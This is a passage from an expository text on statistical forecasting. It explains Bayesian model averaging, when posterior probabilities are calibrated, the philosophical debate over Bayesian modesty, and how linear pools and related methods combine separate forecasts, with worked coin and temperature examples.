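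Averaging over the biases, rather than using the best one, keeps the more flexible structure from being favoured automatically. With a bias of 1, three heads have probability 1, eight times their probability with a fair coin, but averaging over all biases gives the flexible structure only a two-to-one advantage. If the tosses are two heads and a tail, their probability is still higher with the best-fitting bias (0.148) than with the fair coin (0.125). The average over all biases is only 0.083, so the weights favour the fair coin by three to two.

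Disagreement between model structures also adds to the uncertainty of the forecast. Suppose two models have posterior weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their forecasts are 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1. The mixture's mean is 11.2. Its variance is the average variance within the models, which is 1, plus the variance between their forecasts, which is 0.7 × 0.3 × 4² = 3.36. The mixture's standard deviation is therefore about 2.1, about twice that of either model alone.

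In *Bayesian averaging of computer models with domain discrepancies*, Kejzlar, Neufcourt and colleagues (2019) show how much averaging reduces the expected squared error of a point forecast. Relative to the first model, the reduction is the square of the product of the second model's weight and the gap between the two forecasts, which here is (0.3 × 4)², or 1.44. Relative to the second model, it is (0.7 × 4)², or 7.84. This is the squared-error counterpart of Aitchison's argument, and it also assumes that the posterior weights are correct. Kejzlar and colleagues report that averaging improved both error and interval coverage on nuclear data.

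Those weights depend partly on a prior over the models, and statisticians don't agree on which prior to use. Porwal and Raftery (2022) compared eight such priors from the literature on linear regression.

### Averaging against selection on real data

Hoeting and colleagues compared averaging with selection by predicting people's body fat percentage from 13 simple body measurements, using data on 251 people. Each measurement can be in or out of the regression, which gives 8,192 possible models. According to the summary by Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006) in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, the leading model had only 14% of the posterior weight and the top ten together had 57%. Three standard selection methods all chose the same eight-measurement model.

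Hoeting and colleagues fitted the models to one part of the data and counted how many of the remaining cases fell inside the 90% prediction intervals. In a comment published with their tutorial, Draper ran the same test on the model with all 13 measurements. Its intervals contained 95.0% of the cases used for fitting but only 86.4% of the held-out cases. The held-out result was better than the selected model's but no better than that of Bayesian model averaging. The theory predicts this ranking, but the evidence for it is weak because the 86.4% figure has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points and comes from a single split of a small dataset.

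Draper then generated an artificial dataset ten times as large, with the same means and correlations. The full model's 90% intervals now contained 89.2% of the held-out cases, with a standard error of 0.9 points. As with the plug-in interval for the normal distribution, the overconfidence largely disappears once there are enough observations for each unknown quantity.

A second example in the tutorial modeled survival with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, using 15 candidate predictors and data from a clinical trial of 312 patients. Hoeting and colleagues removed eight patients with missing values and split the rest into two parts with about the same number of deaths. Stepwise selection, which drops predictors one at a time, chose the model that had the most posterior weight on the full data, but that weight was only 17%.

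They scored the forecasts with a version of the log score, based on the probability that each death would be that of the patient who died rather than of another patient still at risk. Lower totals are better. Averaging scored 217.1, the stepwise model 220.7, and the single model with the most posterior weight 221.6. Averaging beat the stepwise model by 3.6 nats over 61 deaths, so the probability it gave to the patient who died was typically about 6% higher.

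Hoeting and colleagues also sorted the held-out patients into risk groups. Of the patients that averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% for the stepwise model and 72% for the top single model. Draper objected that these percentages have standard errors of five or six points and called the result "hardly a rousing victory" for averaging. He expected that repeating the test over many random splits of the data would probably confirm a difference, but a small one in practical terms. The test was also not very demanding, since it had hundreds of patients and only about fifteen predictors.

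Later comparisons mostly favour averaging too. Kaplan and Lee (2018) found that it predicted better than any of the individual models in data from large-scale educational assessments, judged by both interval coverage and the log score. *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, by Le and Clarke (2022), gives conditions under which six kinds of average, including the Bayesian one, eventually predict at least as well as each of their components. These theorems apply as the data grow without limit, so they don't settle what to do with ten observations. Le and Clarke point out that a simple but wrong model can predict better than a complex, correct one when the sample is too small for the complex model.

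Even when combining models helps, the weighted mean may not be the best way to combine them. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, propose taking the median of the models' forecasts, weighted by posterior probability. If three models forecast 10, 11 and 20 with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the weighted mean is 12.85 and the weighted median is 11. They argue that the median generally predicts better than Bayesian model averaging over a range of problems in which a true model exists but is inaccessible to the analyst. The median limits the influence of one extreme forecast, but it is a single number and doesn't replace the predictive distribution.

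### Forecasting beyond the range of the data

In all these tests, the new cases resembled the ones used for fitting. *Does Bayesian Model Averaging improve polynomial extrapolations?* (Connell, Billig and Phillips, 2021) addresses the harder problem of predicting a curve's height beyond the range of ten noisy points. Physicists face this problem when they fit a series in powers of energy to low-energy measurements and need to predict a value at higher energy.

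Connell and colleagues placed the points between x = 0 and x = 0.32, with random errors of 5%, and fitted polynomials of every degree from 0 (a constant) to 6, giving each degree the same prior weight. They then forecast the curve at 0.38, just past the data, and at 0.64, twice as far as the last point. To measure coverage, they drew a new observation at the target, generated 100 sets of ten points and counted how often each model's intervals contained that observation. They repeated this for 20 different target observations.

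One of the curves falls from 1 at the start to 0.65 at the last data point and 0.45 at the far target. The straight line had the most posterior weight, but its intervals were much too narrow. The degree-6 polynomial fitted the points most closely, but its intervals were too wide because ten points leave its higher coefficients almost undetermined. The quadratic was close to perfectly calibrated. The average was better calibrated than the straight line and the degree-6 polynomial, but worse than the quadratic.

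The average was also overconfident in its narrow intervals and underconfident in its wide ones. Intervals meant to contain 20% of outcomes, for example, contained fewer, because the straight line's sharp peak dominated the centre of the forecast. The wide intervals contained too many outcomes because the higher-degree polynomials gave the forecast long tails. At the far target, even the 80% intervals contained every observation. A single coverage figure, such as the one for 90% intervals in the body-fat study, would not show this pattern.

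The other curve rises from 0.25 to 1.09 over the range of the data, then climbs steeply to 4.23 at the far target and goes to infinity at x = 1. Every polynomial predicted too low a value with too much confidence, and so did the average. Neither curve is a polynomial, so both sets of hypotheses were misspecified. Averaging helped with the gentle curve because some of the polynomials still predicted it well, but no choice of weights could have corrected the forecast for the steep one.

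For the gentle curve, the quadratic alone would have predicted better than the average over polynomials. But the ten points favoured the straight line, so a forecaster could not have known from them to choose the quadratic. The posterior weights measure how well each polynomial accounts for the data between 0 and 0.32, and a polynomial that does this well may still predict poorly at 0.64.

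## When a Bayesian average is calibrated and when its prior misleads it

Posterior weights depend on both the prior and the data, and the prior matters most when data are few. The mixture's forecasts for the bag of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 coins were calibrated because the bag held equal numbers of each type and the forecaster assumed that it did. This is a case of a general theorem, but forecasters can seldom check whether the theorem's condition holds.

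### Why the right prior gives calibrated forecasts

Suppose a random draw picks the true hypothesis, with chances equal to the forecaster's prior weights, and the data then come from that hypothesis. Hypotheses with a posterior weight of 30% will then be true 30% of the time, and likewise for every other weight. This holds at any sample size, including a single observation.

To prove it, take one hypothesis with prior weight w. Let P(x) be the probability it gives to data x, and M(x) the mixture's probability of x. Over many repetitions of the whole process:

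share of repetitions in which the hypothesis is true and the data are x = w × P(x)

share of repetitions in which the data are x = M(x)

Dividing the first share by the second gives w × P(x) / M(x), the proportion of cases with data x in which the hypothesis is true. This is also the hypothesis's posterior weight. If several different data sets each give it a weight of, say, 30%, it is true in 30% of the cases for each data set, and so in 30% of all those cases combined.

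The same reasoning applies to intervals. For any data set, an interval that holds 90% of the posterior probability contains the true value in 90% of the repetitions that produce that data set, and therefore in 90% of all repetitions.

The theorem guarantees calibration only on average over the prior, so the forecasts can be poor for particular true values. Suppose the quantities a laboratory measures follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its instrument adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After a single reading y, the posterior distribution is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so the 95% interval is y/2 ± 1.39. When the true value is 0, such intervals contain it 99% of the time. When it is 2, they contain it 78% of the time, and when it is 3, only 41%. Coverage averaged over the prior is still exactly 95% because large values are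 rare. If a laboratory mainly cares about large values, its intervals will miss them much more than 5% of the time.

### A bag with the wrong mix

Now suppose the prior is wrong. A bag holds only 0.2 and 0.8 coins, and 90% of them are 0.2 coins, but the forecaster gives the two types equal prior weight. She draws a coin and tosses it a few times.

| Tosses seen | Her weight on the 0.8 coin | Share of such coins that are 0.8 |
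|---|---|---|
| One tail | 20% | 2.7% |
| None | 50% | 10% |
| One head | 80% | 31% |
| Two heads | 94% | 64% |
| Three heads | 98.5% | 88% |
| Five heads | 99.9% | 99.1% |

After one head, she also gives the next toss a 68% chance of heads, but only 38% of those tosses land heads, so she is badly overconfident. After one tail, she is underconfident, because she gives an 80% probability to the coin being the 0.2 coin, and it is that coin 97% of the time.

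Her posterior odds on the 0.8 coin are nine times too high in every row, because her prior odds are 1 to 1 when they should be 1 to 9, and the data multiply both by the same amount. Each head multiplies the odds by four, so her error equals the effect of about one and a half heads. That is more than the evidence from a single toss but much less than the evidence from five heads.

The error never fully disappears, though. After five heads she puts the chance that she has a 0.2 coin at 1 in 1,025, but the correct figure is 1 in 115. The difference hardly matters to someone betting at even money, but it could ruin someone who offers odds of 500 to 1.

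### Priors inside the models

A similar mistake is harder to see when the hypotheses are models with unknown parameters. A forecaster who gives two models equal prior weight can still decide the comparison without realising it, through the prior she chooses for one model's parameters. This is because each model's posterior weight depends on how probable the data are on average over the prior for its parameters.

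A forecaster has a single measurement of 2.5, with a known error of standard deviation 1. In one model, the true effect is zero. In the other, there is some effect, and its size has a normal prior with mean 0. The forecaster gives the models equal weight and must choose the width of the second model's prior.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior weight of the "some effect" model | Its estimate of the effect | Mixture's estimate |
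|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.48 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 2.50 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2.50 | 0.06 |

The prior's width makes almost no difference to the second model's own estimate, because the measurement far outweighs all three priors. But widening the prior lowers the mixture's estimate from 1.70 to almost zero. A wide prior puts most of its probability on effects that would have produced a very different measurement. Once the prior is wide enough, making it ten times wider makes the data about ten times less probable under that model.

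Under a prior with a standard deviation of 100, a real effect has a 92% chance of being larger than 10 in one direction or the other, which is a substantive assumption even though the prior may look like an admission of ignorance. By the theorem, the weight of 0.19 is calibrated if half of all such effects are zero and the rest are spread as widely as under this prior. If real effects are usually a few units in size, the weight is too low.

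More data eventually correct this, but a wider prior increases the amount required. Widening the prior tenfold lowers the second model's log marginal likelihood by about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If the true effect is 0.5, each new measurement shifts the comparison back towards that model by an average of 0.125 nats, so making up the loss takes about 18 measurements.

In a blog post on a paper written with Gelman and Betancourt, Simpson explains the problem by treating the prior and the model together as a way to generate new data, by drawing a parameter value from the prior and then drawing data using that value. The model's weight depends on how probable this process makes the actual data, so every part of the prior counts, including values that nobody considers realistic. A flat prior with infinite total weight can't generate data this way. It worked well for the mean and standard deviation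 of three measurements, but a forecaster can't use it for a parameter that only one of her models contains. Simpson and his co-authors prefer to compare and weight models by how well they predict data left out of the fitting.

### What a coherent forecaster must believe about herself

Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster with coherent beliefs must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, if she makes one forecast a day and learns each outcome before making the next. This holds even if her prior is bad, so she cannot expect her own record to reveal the problem. Beliefs are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, which ensures that nobody can sell her a set of bets that she thinks fair but that is certain to lose her money.

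Each day's error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero whatever has happened so far, because otherwise she would have announced a different forecast. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and none has a variance above 1/4. Over n days, the average error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.16 for ten days and 0.05 for a hundred. Dawid's full proof shows that the average error goes to zero with probability one. This also holds for any infinite selection of days, such as all those with a forecast near 30%, provided that the critic choosing them picks each day before its outcome is known.

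Suppose a Bayesian forecaster announces, every day, a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is as likely as not to exceed. By her own probabilities, the results are like tosses of a fair coin. If 80 of the next 100 maxima are higher than she announced, she must put it down to chance, even though she gave that outcome a probability of about one in two billion. Likewise, if the forecaster with the two-coin bag is certain that the mix is equal, she expects half of all first tosses to land heads. If only 26 out of 100 do, she can't conclude that the mix is wrong, because her prior gives every other mix zero probability.

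She also cannot correct her forecasts by looking at her record. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days when she said 30%. She already knew this when she arrived at her next forecast of 30%, so changing it to 20% would give one event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid concluded that such sequential recalibration is incoherent.

He did not conclude that forecasters shouldn't do it. He was attracted to what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, under which no real possibility should get a probability of zero, and long-run miscalibration is a real possibility. He advised treating one's own probabilities like the output of a statistical program, which people use while it works and repair when it fails. He admitted that the repaired forecasts are not guaranteed to be better.

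Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but found it less troubling. He pointed out that coherence is a weak requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent. He also asked what finite record should lead a forecaster to conclude that she is miscalibrated, since no finite record determines what happens in the limit. This second problem matters more for a forecaster with ten outcomes, because an average error of 0.16 would not be unusual even if her probabilities were perfect.

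Dawid left open whether a forecaster with some coherent prior could take her own record into account so well that she would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no such prior exists. Suppose the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the true chance is the forecast plus 50 percentage points. If the forecast is higher, the true chance is 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% then brings rain 80% of the time, and a forecast of 70% brings it 30% of the time. No forecast matches the chance of rain it produces, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every probability she keeps using.

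The same trick works against any method that announces a definite probability, Bayesian or not. This result means that no prior is safe in every conceivable world, but it is no reason to distrust a particular weather forecaster, because real weather does not depend on forecasts.

### Immodesty, and whether the replies help

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) turned Dawid's worry into a general objection. His main example is a forecaster who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is periodic. No finite stretch of digits can settle this. Suppose she is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen, some further digits would bring her probability of "periodic" to at least one half and others would bring it below one half.

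An adversary can keep such a forecaster changing her mind forever. He shows her digits from a periodic sequence until her probability that she is seeing a periodic sequence rises above one half, then digits from a non-periodic one until it falls below, and repeats. Belot proves that such sequences are "typical" in a topological sense. If two players build a sequence by taking turns adding blocks of digits, a property is typical in this sense when the second player can always force the finished sequence to have it.

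Calibration fails in the same sense. The second player makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, for long enough to spoil the forecaster's record. So every Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences, yet assigns this a probability of zero. Belot accepts that other methods also fail on typical sequences, but he objects that a Bayesian has to be certain she won't be miscalibrated.

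He notes that the trouble does not arise for repeated tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, where any prior that puts some weight near every possible bias will lead to the truth with probability one. But when each trial has infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can put weight near every hypothesis and still lead the forecaster to the wrong one. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, identifies several classes of problems in which reaching the truth is typical. However, every sufficiently complex class also contains problems in which it is not.

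Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replied by questioning countable additivity, one of the axioms the theorems assume. This rule says that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians, including Bruno de Finetti, never accepted it as a requirement of rationality. Without it, a forecaster can be as humble as she likes, giving a positive probability to never reaching the truth. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, extended the idea to priors that give positive probability to every failure that is typical in Belot's sense.

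Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) object in *Deceptive Credences* that this humility can have no effect on a forecaster's decisions. In Elga's example, a forecaster who asks whether the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.9 knows in advance that she will become certain of the wrong answer. But once she is certain, her certainty feels no different from a justified one, and she makes the same decisions as someone who had never doubted herself. The paper also shows that some of Nielsen and Stewart's priors have the same defect.

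Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, criticize Belot's standard instead. On a typical sequence, the running frequency of heads swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Tosses of a coin with any fixed bias have probability zero of behaving like this. A forecaster who took typical sequences as her guide to what might happen would need extreme opinions about frequencies before seeing any data. This seems a strong reply to the charge that Bayesians neglect typical sequences, but it leaves Dawid's original puzzle unsolved.

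This dispute matters little to a forecaster with little data, because it is about what happens over an endless sequence. A few tosses of a coin from the bag have only finitely many possible results, and for a finite list of events the disputed axiom adds nothing to ordinary additivity. The two-coin forecaster could accept Elga's argument in full and still say 80% after one head.

Cisewski and colleagues propose another test of modesty that is more useful to her, which is whether opinions respond to new facts. Suppose she admits that she doesn't know the mix, and gives equal weight to bags in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the coins are 0.8. Her average for the share of 0.8 coins is still one half, so when the first coin lands heads she still gives 80% to its being a 0.8 coin. She then watches one toss from each of twenty other coins, and five land heads, making six heads in 21 tosses. Most of her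 weight moves to the 10% mix, and the next time a new coin lands heads she gives 41% to its being a 0.8 coin. The right figure is 31%. The forecaster who was certain of an equal mix still says 80%.

So doubt about the prior helps only when the forecaster sees enough similar cases to learn from. In a one-off problem, it doesn't change the first forecast, and she has to get the prior roughly right by other means.

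### Tests on evolutionary trees

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA routinely report a posterior probability for a tree, and simulations can show how often trees with a given probability are correct. In *Frequentist properties of Bayesian posterior probabilities of phylogenetic trees*, Huelsenbeck and Rannala (2004) generated artificial DNA sequences on known trees and tried to recover the trees. They used a simple model, in which all changes between DNA letters are equally likely, and a richer one, in which rates vary with the kind of change and its position in the sequence.

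When the model used for the analysis matched the one that generated the data, the posterior probabilities were about right, as the theorem predicts. When the analysis used the simple model on data from the rich one, the probabilities were much too high. In the opposite case they were slightly too low. The errors differ in size because the rich model contains the simple one as a special case. Using the rich model on data from the simple one spreads some probability over complications that are absent, but using the simple model on data from the rich one excludes the true model.

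Morrison (2010), in *Bayesian posterior probabilities*, disputed the first finding. He replotted the results as the difference between the stated probability and the share of correct trees, which is easier to read than points scattered near a diagonal. The new plots showed that the stated probabilities were slightly too high even with the matching model, mainly between about 0.3 and 0.9. The excess grew with sequence length and reached 0.05 at 1,000 DNA letters. With the oversimplified model, the stated probability was at worst nearly twice the true one.

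The theorem rules out a real excess in the matching case if the trees came from the prior used in the analysis and the posterior was computed exactly. If Morrison is right, one of these conditions must have failed. His evidence is rather weak, however. He worked from results already grouped into 20 bins, and his test for an excess with the simple model gave a p-value of 0.031. He called it a rough check and said that the original data would be a better basis. He advised assuming that the probabilities are too optimistic unless the model is known to be too rich. That is sensible whoever is right about the matching case, since models of real evolution are nearly always too simple.

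Averages over many trees can also hide errors on particular ones, just as the laboratory's 95% intervals did for large values. Kolaczkowski and Thornton (2009), in *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, looked for such errors using trees of four species. Two species that were not each other's closest relatives had changed a great deal (long branches), and the other two had changed very little. Even with the correct model of evolution, Bayesian analysis tended to group the long branches together.

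Maximum likelihood uses the best-fitting branch lengths instead of averaging over them. The Bayesian method needed the branch separating the two true pairs to be 25% longer than maximum likelihood did to find the right tree 95% of the time. With a more complex model, which was also correct, it needed the branch to be twice as long.

Here the plug-in method did better than the average, probably partly because of the prior on branch lengths. One common default treats all lengths between 0 and 5 changes per position as equally plausible, so it puts only 1% of its weight on lengths below 0.05, the length of the short outer branches in these simulations. Other available priors did not remove the bias, and some made it much worse. Kolaczkowski and Thornton chose difficult trees on purpose, and they expect the two methods to agree across a wide range of conditions. But biologists seldom have reliable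 information about branch lengths, so most analyses rely on defaults not chosen to match the frequencies of real trees.

### Checking the computation

The theorem also gives programmers a way to test their software. Few realistic models have a posterior distribution that can be written as a formula, so programs approximate it by drawing a large sample of parameter values. Simulation-based calibration, which King (2026) describes in *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, checks whether they do this correctly. The tester draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset with it, runs the program on that dataset and notes where the true value ranks among the sampled ones, repeating the process many times.

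If the program is correct, the true value is one more draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the sampled values. With 99 sampled values, for example, the true one should fall in each of the 100 possible places equally often. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the documentation for the statistics program Stan, adds that evenly distributed ranks imply correct coverage for every posterior interval. Ranks that pile up at both ends mean the program's posteriors are too narrow, just as a U-shaped PIT histogram means that forecasts are too narrow.

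The check can't detect a bad prior or a wrong model, because the tester uses the same prior and model to simulate the data and to analyse them. The two-coin forecaster would pass it perfectly. Half the coins in her simulations are 0.8, whatever the real bag contains, so when she says 80% she is right 80% of the time.

The check can also miss faults in the program that appear only for parameter values the prior rarely produces, so a program that passes may still fail when the real data point to such values. In a newer version, the tester therefore draws parameter values from the posterior for the real data, simulates a second dataset from each, and has the program analyse the real and simulated data together. The ranks of the original draws should again be evenly spread.

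King applied both versions to BEAST 2, a program that estimates when branches of an evolutionary tree split, using one dataset of related words across Indo-European languages and another of horsefly DNA. The program passed, which meant that it had correctly computed the consequences of its assumptions. But separate tests showed that one of those assumptions, the model of how trees grow, did not quite fit either dataset. For the languages, trees simulated from the fitted model differed from the estimated ones in total length and in how many of the sampled languages were ancestors of others.

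A program could pass the test even if it ignored the data and always returned draws from the prior. The true value would still be one more draw from the same distribution, so the ranks would be evenly spread. King's results contain a milder case. The language trees behind the simulated datasets ranged in age from about 6,000 to 13,000 years. When BEAST 2 analysed each of these datasets together with the real one, it estimated the age at around 8,000 years every time, with no gain in precision. Those estimates were well calibrated, but the extra data added almost no information about the tree's age.

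## Why averaging separate forecasts lowers their confidence

So far, a single forecaster has used one set of data to weight several hypotheses. Often, though, the forecasts come from separate people or models, each with its own evidence. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two tasks. Model averaging deals with uncertainty about the model, while forecast combination tries to make a better forecast from finished ones, which can include expert judgements. The linear pool, a common way to combine forecasts, ignores how much of their evidence is shared.

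Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. Someone draws a coin and tosses it twice. Ana sees only the first toss, Ben sees only the second, and both tosses land heads. A head is four times as likely from a 0.8 coin as from a 0.2 coin, so Ana and Ben each give an 80% probability that it is a 0.8 coin. The average of their forecasts is also 80%. But anyone who had seen both tosses would put the odds at 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

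If Ana and Ben had watched the same toss, their only evidence would be one head, and 80% would be right. The pool gives 80% in both cases because it uses only the two stated probabilities.

Over many coins, Ana and Ben will both say 80% about a third of the time, both say 20% about a third of the time, and disagree on the rest. When they disagree, the pool gives 50%, which is correct. When they agree, the pool repeats their shared forecast, but the coin is a 0.8 coin 94% of the time when both say 80% and 6% of the time when both say 20%. So the pool is underconfident, although Ana and Ben are both calibrated.

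This is consistent with the previous section, where mixtures with the right prior were calibrated, because the hypotheses in those mixtures were not calibrated forecasters. Someone who gave heads a probability of 0.8 on the next toss of every coin in this bag would see heads only half the time. Bayes' rule also changed the weights as the data came in, whereas a linear pool normally uses the same weights for every case.

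### The linear pool theorem

Gneiting and Ranjan prove the general result using PIT values, the probabilities plotted in the histograms of the first section. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. Overconfidence raises the variance, and underconfidence lowers it.

The pool's probability of any range of results is the weighted average of its members' probabilities. Its PIT value is therefore the weighted average of theirs. For two members with PIT values Z₁ and Z₂ and weights w₁ and w₂:

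Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂

var(Z) = w₁² var(Z₁) + w₂² var(Z₂) + 2w₁w₂ cov(Z₁, Z₂)

The covariance of two quantities can't exceed the larger of their variances. The three coefficients, w₁², w₂² and 2w₁w₂, add up to (w₁ + w₂)², which is 1. So the variance of Z can't exceed the larger of the members' variances, and the same argument works for any number of members.

If both members are calibrated, the variance of the pool's PIT values is at most 1/12. It equals 1/12 only if the members' PIT values always coincide, which means their forecasts do too. Pooling two distinct calibrated forecasts with any positive weights therefore always produces an underconfident forecast. For example, with equal weights and a correlation of 0.5 between the members' PIT values, the variance is 0.0625.

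### Disagreement and the size of the effect

The more the members disagree, the more underconfident the pool is. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives an exact formula for a family of scores that includes the Brier score but not the log score. Write D for the members' average disagreement. For two equally weighted forecasts of a yes-or-no event, this is a quarter of the squared difference between them, averaged over all cases. If the members' stated uncertainty is right on average, then:

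pool's actual penalty = members' average penalty − D

penalty implied by the pool's own probabilities = members' average penalty + D

The implied penalty is the penalty a forecaster would expect if the pool's probabilities were right. It exceeds the actual penalty by 2D, which is Krüger's measure of the pool's underconfidence.

Ana and Ben each have an average Brier penalty of 0.160. They disagree on 32% of the coins, with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, so D is 0.32 × 0.6² / 4, or 0.029. The pool's actual penalty is 0.131, which is better than either member's. Its implied penalty is higher, at 0.189, so the pool is underconfident. Someone who saw both tosses would have a penalty of 0.118.

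The formula holds only on average. In this example, all the underconfidence comes from the coins on which Ana and Ben agree, where D is zero. On the coins they disagree about, the pool's 50% is exactly right. So a forecaster can't use the disagreement on a single forecast to decide how much to correct it.

The pool always does at least as well as the average of its members under these scores, but it may do worse than the best member. Krüger simulated three forecasters who each knew a different part of what determined an outcome. He scored them by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every threshold. When the three were equally well informed, each had a penalty of 1.05, and the equally weighted pool had a penalty of 0.96. When one forecaster was about 30% more accurate than the others, that forecaster's penalty was 1.01 and the pool's was 1.09.

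### When the members are overconfident

Pooling lowers confidence, which helps if the members are overconfident. Suppose Ana and Ben both overreact to what they see, and treat one head as if it were two. Each then says 94% after a head, but is right only 80% of the time. When both say 94%, the pooled forecast is also 94%, which is the correct probability given the two heads. When they disagree, the pooled forecast is 50%, which is also correct. The pool is therefore perfectly calibrated even though both forecasters are badly overconfident, and its Brier penalty is 0.118, compared with 0.180 for each of them alone.

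Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools have done so well in practice, since the forecasts they combine are often overconfident. But the improvement depends on the members having different evidence. If Ana and Ben both watch the same toss and overreact to it in the same way, the pooled forecast is 94% and is right 80% of the time, just like their individual forecasts. A later section covers shared errors.

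### Ways to restore the lost confidence

Some corrections use log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does. If one forecaster says 50% and another says 99%, averaging the probabilities gives about 75%, while averaging the log odds gives about 91%. But when both forecasters say 80%, averaging log odds also gives 80%, so this method alone doesn't help in the example of the two heads.

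The forecaster can then multiply the average log odds by a factor greater than 1, often called "extremizing", which pushes the probability away from 50%. For Ana and Ben the right factor is 2, which turns 80% into 94%. It would be 10 for ten forecasters who each watched a different independent toss, and 1 for any number of forecasters who watched the same toss. Choosing a factor therefore means making an assumption about how much evidence the forecasters share.

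Doubling the log odds also assumes that Ana and Ben started at 50%. In the previous section, one bag contained 0.8 coins and 0.2 coins in a ratio of 1 to 9. If Ana and Ben know this, each will say 31% after seeing a head, and the right answer after two heads is 64%. Doubling the log odds moves the pooled forecast the wrong way, from 31% to 16%. They need to measure the evidence from the 10% they started with. Each head multiplied the odds by four, so the combined odds should be sixteen times the original 1 to 9.

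The right factor may differ even when forecasters start at 50% and have separate evidence. In an example adapted from Gneiting and Ranjan, an event happens if the sum of three independent random numbers is positive, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Ana sees the first number, Ben sees the second, and nobody sees the third. If both say 80%, each must have seen 1.19. The event then fails only if the third number is below −2.38, so its probability is 99%. This is higher than the right answer in the coin example because each forecaster had to treat the other's number as noise, and pooling the two numbers removes that noise.

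Two forecasts of 80% can justify a combined forecast of 80%, 94% or 99%, depending on where they came from. A forecaster who doesn't know where they came from has to estimate the correction from past results.

The beta-transformed pool does this by passing the linear pool's probability through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two adjustable parameters. If both parameters are 1, the probability doesn't change. If both are 3, 50% stays where it is and 80% becomes 94%, which is almost exactly the correction Ana and Ben need. Unequal parameters can also correct a tendency to forecast too high or too low. For forecasts of continuous quantities, Gneiting and Ranjan prove that, under mild conditions, some choice of parameters gives the pool's PIT values the right variance, which an ordinary linear pool can't guarantee with any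 choice of weights.

Weather forecasters have also used a spread-adjusted pool, which uses one extra parameter to narrow or widen every member's distribution around its own median before averaging. It works well for calibrated or overconfident members, although Gneiting and Ranjan show that it can't correct every possible set of forecasts.

They tested these corrections on simulated data. The outcome was the sum of five random quantities. Three were each known to only one forecaster, one was known to all three forecasters, and one was known to nobody. They fitted each method to 500 past cases and tested it on 500 new ones. The bottom row of the table is the theoretical result for someone who knows everything any of the three forecasters knew.

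| Forecast | Typical standard deviation | Variance of PIT values | Log score penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 1.73 | 0.085 | 1.992 |
| Linear pool | 1.94 | 0.066 | 1.922 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.62 | 0.081 | 1.892 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.57 | 0.084 | 1.886 |
| All the information | 1.00 | 0.083 | 1.419 |

Both corrections brought the PIT variance close to the ideal 0.083, but they closed only about 7% of the gap in log score between the linear pool and a forecaster with all the information. If the members can share their evidence, doing so will usually improve the forecast far more than a better formula for combining their probabilities.

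### Averaging quantiles instead of probabilities

A forecaster can also average forecasts of a quantity by quantile. This means finding the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below under each forecast, averaging those values, and repeating this for every other percentage. Suppose two forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are normal distributions with means of 10 and 14 degrees and standard deviations of 1. The linear pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of 2.2, while the quantile average has a single peak at 12 and a standard deviation of 1.

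Quantile averaging keeps the average spread of the individual forecasts and doesn't widen the combined forecast when they disagree. Krüger proves that, under mild conditions, if the forecasts' stated uncertainty is right on average, their quantile average is at least as confident as the linear pool but not overconfident, as measured by the CRPS. He also proves that quantile averaging does not fully restore calibration.

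In his simulation, when the three forecasters were equally well informed, each one's distribution had an average variance of 3.5. The linear pool's variance averaged 4.17, because disagreement between the forecasters added 0.67, while the quantile average's variance stayed at 3.5. Both methods have the same mean, and its expected squared error was only 2.83. The average forecast was more accurate than any single one, but both methods gave distributions too wide to reflect this. The CRPS was 0.96 for the linear pool and 0.95 for the quantile average, compared with 0.68 for a forecast that used all the information.

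If the members are overconfident, the linear pool's extra spread is useful, and quantile averaging loses it. In the temperature example, the two forecasts are four standard deviations apart, so at least one of them is almost certainly wrong or too narrow. A quantile average with a standard deviation of 1 would not account for this. Krüger describes the evidence from real forecasts as mixed.

### How few past forecasts are too few

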